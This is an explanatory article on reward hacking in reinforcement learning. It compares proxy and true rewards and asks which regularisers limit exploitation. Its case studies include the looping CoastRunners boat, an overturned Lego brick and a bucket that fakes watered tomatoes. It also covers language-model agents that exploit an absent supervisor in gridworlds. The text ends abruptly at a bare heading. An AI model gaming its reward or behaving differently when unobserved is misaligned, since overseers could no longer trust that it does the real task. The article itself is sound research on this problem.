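# Reward Proxies, Degenerate Strategies and Regularisation in Reinforcement Learning

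## Proxy rewards, degenerate strategies and regularisers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, control robots and, more recently, write code. The reward is meant to express the task, but it is often only a proxy, and a program can sometimes earn a lot of reward without doing the task. Regularisation techniques discourage a program from fitting its training signal too closely. Researchers developed many of them to cope with a shortage of data, so it is not obvious that they help when the signal itself is wrong.

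### The learning loop

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a loop between the agent, which learns, and the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

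An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on the state. Today the policy is usually a neural network that maps the state to a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run, such as a single game: G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. If a task has no natural end, a discount factor shrinks the later rewards. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to increase the expected return. Many algorithms also train a value network to predict the return from a given state, which helps judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

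In this loop, the designer can convey a goal to the agent only through the reward, so Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. A program also rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the signal the agent trains on. Designers would use the true reward if they could, but some goals are hard to observe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an office robot can confirm that the office is clean only through imperfect sensors. Other goals take too long to check, since nobody can spend hours inspecting the result of every training run. Even a goal that is easy to state may be reached so rarely that an untrained agent never achieves it, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps,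 as in the chess case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the course, says that designers usually end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and that these often work well.

A proxy may be a hand-written formula, such as a game score. It may also be a reward model, which is a network trained on human or machine judgements to predict reward, or the result of a verifier, which is an automatic check such as a set of unit tests for code.

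A hypothetical cleaning robot has 100 time steps in a dirty room, and its designer gives it one point for every step at which its camera shows no dirt. Sweeping the floor takes 40 steps, after which the robot collects 60 points. If it instead lowers a shutter over the lens at the first step, it collects 100. The designer wanted a clean floor, so the true reward is one point for every step at which the floor is actually clean. Sweeping then has a true return of 60, and lowering the shutter has a true return of 0. A training algorithm that compares behaviour by camera points alone will favour the shutter once the robot has tried it.

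Lowering the shutter is a degenerate strategy, meaning behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task. An agent is reward hacking when it learns or uses such a strategy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for much the same thing.

The obvious fixes have limited effect. Amodei and colleagues, who give the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes, consider capping the reward. A cap rules out strategies with extremely high rewards, but it does not stop this robot, which receives only the reward for a spotless room. If the designer instead rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, the robot can make messes and clean them, as the textbook section *Social Impact* describes.

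Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm may therefore make the outcome worse by finding an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. Further training can have the same effect within a single run. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern from earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising. Overoptimisation is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward.

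### Overfitting and the supervised regularisers

Most regularisers come from supervised learning, where a network trains on examples paired with the right answer, such as labelled photographs. Training lowers the loss, which measures the network's errors on those examples. But the designer cares about the error on new examples, and estimates it using a test set that the network never trains on.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, including their accidental features, and then do badly on new data. The gap between training error and test error measures this overfitting. It is caused by sampling error, because the training set is a finite sample whose patterns differ somewhat from those in the world. More data of the same kind shrinks the gap. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, defines regularisation as the strategies that reduce test error,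 possibly while increasing training error. Overfitting does not always increase with network size. According to the textbook section *Generalization in Deep Learning*, modern networks often fit their training data perfectly, and making them even more expressive can lower the error on new data.

Four supervised regularisers recur in the literature on reinforcement learning.

- **Weight decay** adds a charge of ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the price. A weight then stays large only if it improves the fit by enough to cover its cost.
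- **Dropout** switches off a random share of the network's units during training and restores them all for testing. The network cannot come to depend on one particular combination of units.
- **Early stopping** tracks the error on a separate validation set and ends training when that error stops falling, even if the training error would fall further.
- **Data augmentation** trains on altered copies of the examples, such as shifted or cropped photographs. For simulated robots, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, multiplied the state by a random factor close to one.

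All of these address sampling error. The robot with the shutter illustrates specification error, a difference between proxy and true reward that remains however much data of the same kind the designer collects. If the designer trained the robot in a million more rooms, it would still get 100 points from the shutter in every one. Early stopping would not catch the problem either if the validation rooms were scored from the same camera, because those scores would also be excellent. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of error when they wrote of objectives that do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

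The distinction between overfitting and reward hacking is less clear when the reward is itself a neural network. A reward model trained on too few judgements will make some mistakes because of sampling error, and more judgements can correct them. But for an agent trained on the model's output, those mistakes are part of the reward, and the agent can exploit them as it could the camera. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether overfitting and reward hacking are fundamentally the same problem.

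### Where a regulariser can act

**The agent's network.** A designer can apply weight decay or dropout to the policy network, the value network or both. Liu and colleagues observed that researchers had largely neglected this, possibly because an agent is usually trained and tested in the same environment, so there seems to be no generalisation gap to close. They argued that a gap remains because the agent trains on a limited number of runs and must act sensibly in states those runs never reached. So weight decay might well make the robot sweep better in an unfamiliar corner. But the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, not on the state of the floor or the camera, and a small-weight network may express "lower the shutter" more easily than a good sweeping route.

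Training a reward model is ordinary supervised learning, so every technique in the list above applies to it. Regularising the reward model acts on errors in the reward itself, at least those that come from sampling error. If the human judges were fooled, a smoother fit to their judgements reproduces the mistake. A hand-written reward, such as the camera score, has no fitted parameters to regularise.

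**The distance from a reference policy.** A reference policy is a trusted policy, often the one from which training starts. A reference penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from it. The agent then maximises

proxy return − β × (divergence from the reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The case for such a penalty is that designers come to trust a proxy by seeing it agree with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into its definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy earned. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the mechanism in a related way, by averaging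 the size of the gap between proxy and true reward over the states and actions the policy visits. While the robot sweeps, the camera is nearly always right and the average is small. Once the robot lowers the shutter, the gap is a full point at every step for the whole episode. The average rises because the policy has moved to states where the proxy is wrong, even though the reward function is unchanged. A penalty that keeps the policy near the reference discourages that move, but it also discourages any real improvement on the reference.

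### KL divergence and the entropy bonus

The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ choosing among actions a, it is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken over the trained policy's own choices. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise.

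Suppose that at the first step the reference policy sweeps with probability 0.99 and lowers the shutter with probability 0.01. A trained policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. A policy that always lowers the shutter has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.61. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the half-and-half case gives about 0.64.

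Whether a penalty of this size deters the robot depends on β. Suppose the choice comes up only once, the two policies act alike afterwards, and the shutter is worth 40 extra points as before. Under the policy with the best penalised score, the odds of lowering the shutter are the reference odds, 1 to 99, multiplied by e^(40/β). With β = 5, the robot lowers the shutter about 97% of the time. With β = 20, it does so about 7% of the time, still more than the reference policy's 1%.

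Another common regulariser is the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its actions. Entropy is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Designers add a multiple of it to the objective so that the agent keeps exploring and does not settle too early on one action. With n actions available, the KL divergence of π from a uniformly random policy is ln n − H(π), so an entropy bonus is a reference penalty whose reference policy acts at random. It encourages varied actions whether or not anyone trusts the resulting behaviour, and an agent that explores more widely may also find the shutter sooner.

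### The question and the kinds of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence about which of these regularisers stops an agent from exploiting a faulty reward, and under what conditions. They differ a good deal in what they can establish.

Case reports show that reward hacking happens, and often exactly how it happens. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 by 2020. People tend to report the striking cases, so such a collection can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs. Individual reports also seldom include a second run with a regulariser for comparison.

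Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. For any finite set of policies there are less trivial exceptions, which is one reason to take restrictions on the policy seriously. However, the result concerns only what could happen. *A Definition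 of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy produced by training will do well or badly.

The most direct way to answer the question is a controlled experiment in which the researcher writes both the proxy and the true reward, trains on the proxy and measures the true reward. The researcher can then change one regulariser while holding the rest fixed. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that constructed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. However, the faults a researcher plants in a proxy may differ from those a designer overlooks.

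Studies of frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, examine agents that people actually use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 model during testing. Outside evaluators can see such behaviour, but usually not the reward or regularisers used in training, and a newer model differs from an older one in many ways at once. To test whether reinforcement learning itself increases reward hacking or only coincides with other changes, such as greater capability, the paper compares sibling models, including DeepSeek-V3.

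## Case reports from games, simulators and sensors

### The boat and the bicycle

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. The game awards nothing directly for progress towards the finish. In 2016 OpenAI's researchers included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and trained an agent on the score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI reported that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle and timed its movement to hit the targets as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

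Circling also scored more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an older loop, from a simulated bicycle that an agent had to balance and then ride to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a magazine article in Danish, describes the balancing task. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

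For the second half, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned reward for approaching the goal on roughly half of each circle and received no penalty for moving away on the other half.

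### Taking the profit out of a loop

The bicycle agent's extra reward is an example of reward shaping, in which an agent is rewarded for steps towards completing a task as well as for completing it. Shaping goes wrong when the agent can collect the rewards for these steps repeatedly.

Suppose a race lasts at most 200 steps, and finishing gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Near the start is a five-step loop with a target that gives a reward of 10 per hit. An agent that stays on the loop for the whole episode hits the target 40 times and earns 400. Looping would still earn more than finishing if the designer tripled the reward for finishing.

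Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe from this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close that state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is just the change in potential.

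In the race, let the five positions on the loop have potentials 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first four moves each earn a bonus of 2. The fifth move takes the boat from 8 back to 0 and loses 8 points, so one circuit earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 8 = 0. Any other potentials would also give zero, because each is added once and subtracted once. Forty circuits now earn nothing. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the finish, finishing still earns exactly 100. A time limit can leave the boat partway round the loop with up to 8 extra points, but that remainder doesn't grow with the number of circuits.

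The general argument takes one more line. Starting from state s₀, the discounted bonuses along any route add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the best policy before shaping stays the best afterwards. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive constant, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. They traced several known bugs in shaping to bonuses that did not have this form.

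Klassen's slides apply the remedy to a simplified bicycle problem. Every move loses 1 point and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, so one step forward and one step back gains 1 point, and the agent can repeat that forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for the step back, the pair of moves loses 2 points.

This changes the reward itself, so it should not be classed as regularisation. After the change, an agent that optimises perfectly will finish the race. A regulariser on the network's weights or on the distance from a reference policy leaves the loop's reward at 400 and is meant to keep the agent from taking the loop.

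Potential-based shaping needs a sound underlying reward, because it preserves that reward's best policies and therefore its faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, but the agent trained on the game's own score, which included no separate reward for finishing. Converting the targets into a potential would have left the agent with nothing to learn from unless OpenAI's researchers had first written a reward for completing the race.

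Designers often do without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. Earlier studies had reported that potential-based bonuses speed up learning, but mostly in gridworlds (small worlds laid out like a chessboard) or other systems with few variables.

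### The overturned brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a complete grasp and stack, and with a reward for stacking alone the arm made no progress. So they paid for the stages in between:

| Stage | Condition | Reward |
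|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingers' pinch point is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

A fuller version added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second. The arm learned the whole task from the ordinary starting position only with these added rewards.

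Popov and colleagues counted a brick as grasped if it was 3 cm up, assuming that the arm must then be holding it. In one version of the reward, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. The agent turned the brick over, which raised its bottom face, and collected the grasping reward without grasping anything.

This exploit arose for a different reason from the boat's. The agent receives the reward at every step on which a condition holds, and an episode has 150 steps. If the faulty version used the amounts in the table, a brick overturned at the very start would earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, while a brick stacked by step 50 would earn 100 over the remaining steps. Stacking would then have been worth far more than flipping, but the agent settled for flipping because it was much easier to discover.

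More exploration would not help the boat in the lagoon, where the loop really is the higher-scoring strategy, but it might have led the arm to a better strategy than the flip. Popov and colleagues aided exploration by starting training episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often began with most of the task done. This made the intermediate rewards unnecessary. With a reward only for stacking, every run learned a robust policy within a million steps. This approach has no grasping reward to exploit, but it needs an existing controller or a human demonstrator.

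The flip was one of several unexpected behaviours. In another version, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because placing it ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In a third, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to grip the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking.

### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a degenerate strategy in physical hardware that arose through artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning. A program scored each design in a population of circuits on a real circuit board, then combined the better designs to make the next generation. The score, called fitness, is equivalent to the proxy reward.

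The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, and Layzell wanted a circuit that managed without one. The program had ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. For a circuit with an average output amplitude a and an average frequency f above 60 Hz, the fitness was

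a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards the target frequency. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit's score consisted only of a.

The amplitude term served the same purpose as the grasping reward in the Lego task. In preliminary runs, Layzell had found that a network of transistors was extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so he rewarded any output, even noise, to get evolution going. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also had high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, connected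 to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. The amplified signal earned the amplitude reward and was steady enough over the 2 milliseconds to score well for frequency too. A longer measurement would probably have exposed these circuits, because their frequency fluctuated rapidly.

Some of the genuine oscillators also depended on the laboratory. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Bird and Layzell remark that such circuits do not always generalise well.

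The radio looks much like overfitting. If the program had scored each circuit in several rooms, some of them shielded from radio waves, the radio would have lost its advantage, much as training on altered photographs stops a network from relying on an accident of its training set. More scoring in the same laboratory would have changed nothing. The radio therefore counts as sampling error if a second room is "more data of the same kind", and as specification error if it isn't. The bicycle is a clearer case of specification error, since circling earns reward wherever the designer puts the goal.

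### Buckets, cameras and human judges

The boat and bicycle agents exploited rewards that accurately measured the wrong thing. An agent can also interfere with the measurement. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small environments for studying such problems. Each has a proxy reward for training and a separate true reward that the agent never sees.

In one environment, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, so an unattended plant has about an even chance of drying within 23 steps. The proxy reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and the true reward is the number that are actually watered. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered. By standing there, the agent earns the maximum proxy reward on every step.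 An agent that walks from plant to plant can hardly match this, because the plants behind it keep drying.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents: A2C, which adjusts a policy network directly, and Rainbow, which learns to estimate the value of each action. Each agent trained for a million steps in each of 20 runs, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. Both agents learned to earn a high proxy reward by altering what they observed, but their true rewards were poor. The researchers had to do a good deal of tuning before the agents maximised the proxy well, and they did not blame the agents or the settings for the result. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward.

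It is hard to see how either agent could have done better with the information it had. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket is a delusion and not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The observations and rewards would be identical, so telling the two apart requires information from another source. One proposal they discuss, by Everitt and colleagues, lets the agent learn about the reward of a state from a different state, so that evidence from several sources can expose a corrupted observation. A reference policy that waters plants in the ordinary way is another such source, and *Correlated Proxies* later used tomato watering to test reference penalties.

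Leike and colleagues also contrast faulty rewards with environments in which the proxy and true rewards are the same but the agent copes badly with change. In those environments, an agent that learns to cope earns more reward, so training pushes it towards the solution, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

A human observer can be the weak sensor. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, with rewards from a model trained on feedback from people watching the hand. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on a flat image, so the judges approved and the reward model learned to score it highly. A robot rewarded by an image classifier could fool the classifier in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues note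 that further feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit the reward model, but for the hovering hand it would have to come from judges who could tell that the hand was empty.

### The gridworlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao reran the gridworlds with language models as the agents. The model reads the grid as text, reasons in words and picks a direction. They first tested four models without training them on the task, for 100 episodes each. An episode lasted at most 50 steps, half the original length, and the model could see its last four steps. The average scores in two of the environments were as follows.

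| Model | Boat race, proxy | Boat race, true | Tomatoes, proxy | Tomatoes, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

In the tomato environment, only the bucket can raise the proxy score above the true score, so three of the four models must have spent time under it. Çağatan and Zhao read the scores as a sign that reward hacking appears without any training. But their prompt gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. They left out the goal and the reward to avoid helping the models recognise a known safety test. A model that walks into the bucket under those conditions may just be exploring an unfamiliar symbol.

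The boat race raises the same doubt. In this simplified version of CoastRunners, the agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. Leike and colleagues designed it so that stepping back and forth on one arrow earns exactly as much as driving laps. Either way the agent gains 1 point every two steps, or about 25 over 50 steps. In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth from step 36 onward, even though its written reasoning mentioned that it had been oscillating. However, its average proxy score was 9.43, well short of 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and came close to the maximum on both the proxy and true scores. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its true score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so the lack of instructions explained part of its low score. It still scored below the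 Thinking model, which had no such instruction.

The paper reports average rewards, not the share of episodes with an exploit, but that share can be calculated for one environment. In "absent supervisor", a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30. The true reward always applies the penalty. The proxy applies it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half the episodes on average. GPT-5-mini's average proxy score was 28.09 and its average true score was 13.39. At 30 points a crossing, the difference of 14.7 corresponds to 49 unsupervised crossings in 100 episodes, or nearly every episode without a supervisor. However, Çağatan and Zhao found that the models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. Because they took it even when the proxy penalised them, it looks more like they didn't know the rule than that they were exploiting it.

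An agent can also get a good true score by accident. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it misidentified the switch-off tile as an item to collect and walked into it.

The training runs are better evidence because the reward did shape the behaviour in them. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on four of the environments, not including tomato watering. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same episode several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In the boat race, every model ended up stepping back and forth on an arrow. The two largest reached a proxy score of about 22, close to the maximum of 25, but a true score near zero.

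In the absent supervisor environment, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a proxy score of about 25 and a true score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model, whose training the researchers had to stop early for lack of budget, reached about 40 and 25. The gap is about 15 points in both cases. The smaller model's scores in those two runs fit a policy of crossing the tile in every episode, while the larger model's scores fit crossing it only when the supervisor is absent. If so, the larger model had learned to exploit the supervisor's absence more precisely, and earned more true reward by doing so.

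Whether these results count as reward hacking depends on the definition. They do under the definition used here, because the models earned high proxy reward without doing the intended task. But training also raised their true reward in the boat race, where their true scores had been between −23 and −29 before training. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires the agent to end up with less true reward than the reference policy, so the boat race would not qualify if the untrained model were the reference.

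Çağatan and Zhao also tested an entropy bonus, a comparison few reports include. At a coefficient of 0.01 the models converged to the same exploits. At 0.1 training broke down and the models produced incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploits to a failure of exploration, in which a competent model settles on the first rewarding strategy and never samples the safe one. That can't be the whole explanation. Even an agent that explored thoroughly would have no reason to prefer the intended behaviour, because the proxy rewards laps and stepping back and forth equally in the boat race, and rewards the shortcut more in absent supervisor.

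Insufficient exploration does explain a failure in another environment, where the agent has to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. The smaller models walked into the water, which ended the episode and stopped the penalty of 1 point per step. The proxy and true rewards are identical in this environment, and reaching the goal would have earned far more. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal, but others did not.

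### Frequency and the missing comparisons

Krakovna and colleagues built their collection by merging existing lists and adding cases that other researchers sent in. The cases cover a wide range of mechanisms. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. But nobody counted the agents that trained on imperfect rewards over the same years and did the task as intended, so the collection can't show how often such failures occur. Deciding which cases belong on the list also takes judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the overturned brick on a spectrum with Move 37, an unexpected and pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, and say they have no objective way to separate undesirable surprises from welcome ones.

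A survey can show how common faulty rewards are, which a collection of cases cannot. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function, applied them to the rewards in earlier research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of them. This suggests that faulty rewards are normal, at least in this field, and that the designers in the famous cases were not unusually careless. The survey does not measure how often reward hacking occurs, because an agent may never find the flaw in its reward or may gain nothing by exploiting it.

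The reports give even less detail about regularisers. OpenAI's account of CoastRunners names neither the learning algorithm nor any regulariser. Randløv's article explains how the balancing agent learned but mentions no regulariser. Popov and colleagues describe the stored experience, exploration noise and learning rates used to train their robot arm, but that description doesn't mention weight decay or dropout. The evolved radio came from evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning.

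Only the two gridworld studies report what regularisation was used. Leike and colleagues gave A2C an entropy bonus with a starting weight between 0.01 and 0.1, and capped the size of its updates. Rainbow had no entropy bonus and explored through random moves, which became rarer over training. Both agents went to the bucket. The language models were trained with a KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.01 and still found their exploits, so a reference penalty does not always prevent them. But the coefficient was the same in every run, so the result does not show what a stronger penalty would have done.

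For the boat, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on whole episodes, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. All three methods would have replaced or supplemented the game's score as the source of the agent's goal, and none is a supervised regulariser.

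## Rewards set by a classifier's confidence

A program can easily detect when a boat crosses a finish line, but nobody has a formula for judging from a camera image whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box. For tasks like draping the cloth, designers collect pictures of the finished task, train a network to recognise them, and use the network's output as the reward.

### From classifier to reward

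Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, give the usual formula as part of a software package for training real robots:

r(s) = log p(success | s).

Here p(success | s) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that state s shows the completed task. The reward is 0 when this probability is 100%, −0.69 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that the reward often rises smoothly as a robot approaches the goal, so it offers some guidance before the first success.

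Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the classifier gives a 1% probability of success to every unfinished state and 99% to a finished one. The reward at each step is the natural log of that probability. A robot that finishes the task in 40 steps earns a total of about −185. If the classifier also wrongly gives 99% to an odd arm pose that the robot can reach in five steps, reaching that pose and holding it until the episode ends earns about −24.

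The classifier is likely to give high scores to some poses that aren't successes, because it learned from a limited set of states and its output is untested on others. Reinforcement learning tries many states and reinforces whatever leads to a high output, so it finds the classifier's false positives as readily as real successes. A good score on held-out images gives little protection if they show the same kinds of states as the training set, since the policy may reach different ones.

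### Images that resemble nothing

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept those that raised an image classifier's confidence in some category. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, every run produced images within 50 generations that looked like static to a person but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

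The digit network had trained on only 60,000 images, so overfitting was an obvious possible explanation for its results. Nguyen and his co-authors therefore repeated the search on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Evolving each pixel separately now worked less well, with a median confidence of about 22% after 20,000 generations. A second method, which builds images from regular patterns, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, and most of its images were still unrecognisable.

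Their leading explanation is that a classifier of this type divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each category. The region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside the region, even if the image is far from any photograph. Training on more photographs of the same kind does little to teach the classifier which part of the region is empty.

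They also tried adding the fooling images to the training set under a new label. This failed for the digit network, where evolution still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For the photograph network, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that gain came from recognising the drawing method. The retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 pictures made by the same method, although people had bred those pictures to look like real objects.

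When Nguyen and colleagues built images by following the classifier's gradient, a penalty on the image made the results more recognisable and slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. The penalty regularised the search for images, much as a reference penalty regularises the policy.

### Visited states as negative examples

Singh and colleagues write that how much a robot exploits a classifier-based reward depends strongly on the negative examples, the states labelled as failures. A fixed classifier is safe from exploitation only if its negative examples cover the entire state space, which is impractical when states are camera images.

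VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, gathers negatives as training proceeds:

1. The designer supplies examples of states in which the task is complete.
2. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The classifier trains to separate the designer's examples, labelled as successes, from the visited states, all labelled as failures.
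4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the new classifier.
5. The process returns to step 2.

Suppose the classifier is trained on 100 success examples and 100 visited states labelled as failures, of which 60 show the odd arm pose and 2 show real success. The pose is labelled a failure all 60 times, so its estimated probability of success falls towards zero. Real success is labelled a success 100 times and a failure twice, so its estimated probability is about 98%. The pose therefore stops earning reward after the robot has used it for a while.

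Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained only once, using states visited by a random policy as negatives. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. When the reward was for being at the goal at every step, the robot ended an average of 0.64 metres from the goal under VICE and 2.71 metres under the fixed classifier. When the reward was for reaching the goal at least once, the averages were 0.62 and 3.93 metres. The robot trained with the fixed classifier therefore ended farther from the goal, on average, than it had started. It may have been moving towards states that the classifier mistook for the goal, but the distances alone can't establish the cause.

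VICE also contains an entropy bonus. Its classifier has the form D = p / (p + π), where p is the learned score for a state and action and π is the policy's probability of that action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. The average of −log π over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy. But the objectives Fu and colleagues used with the fixed classifier also include an entropy term, so the bonus does not explain VICE's advantage.

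### Questions to the user

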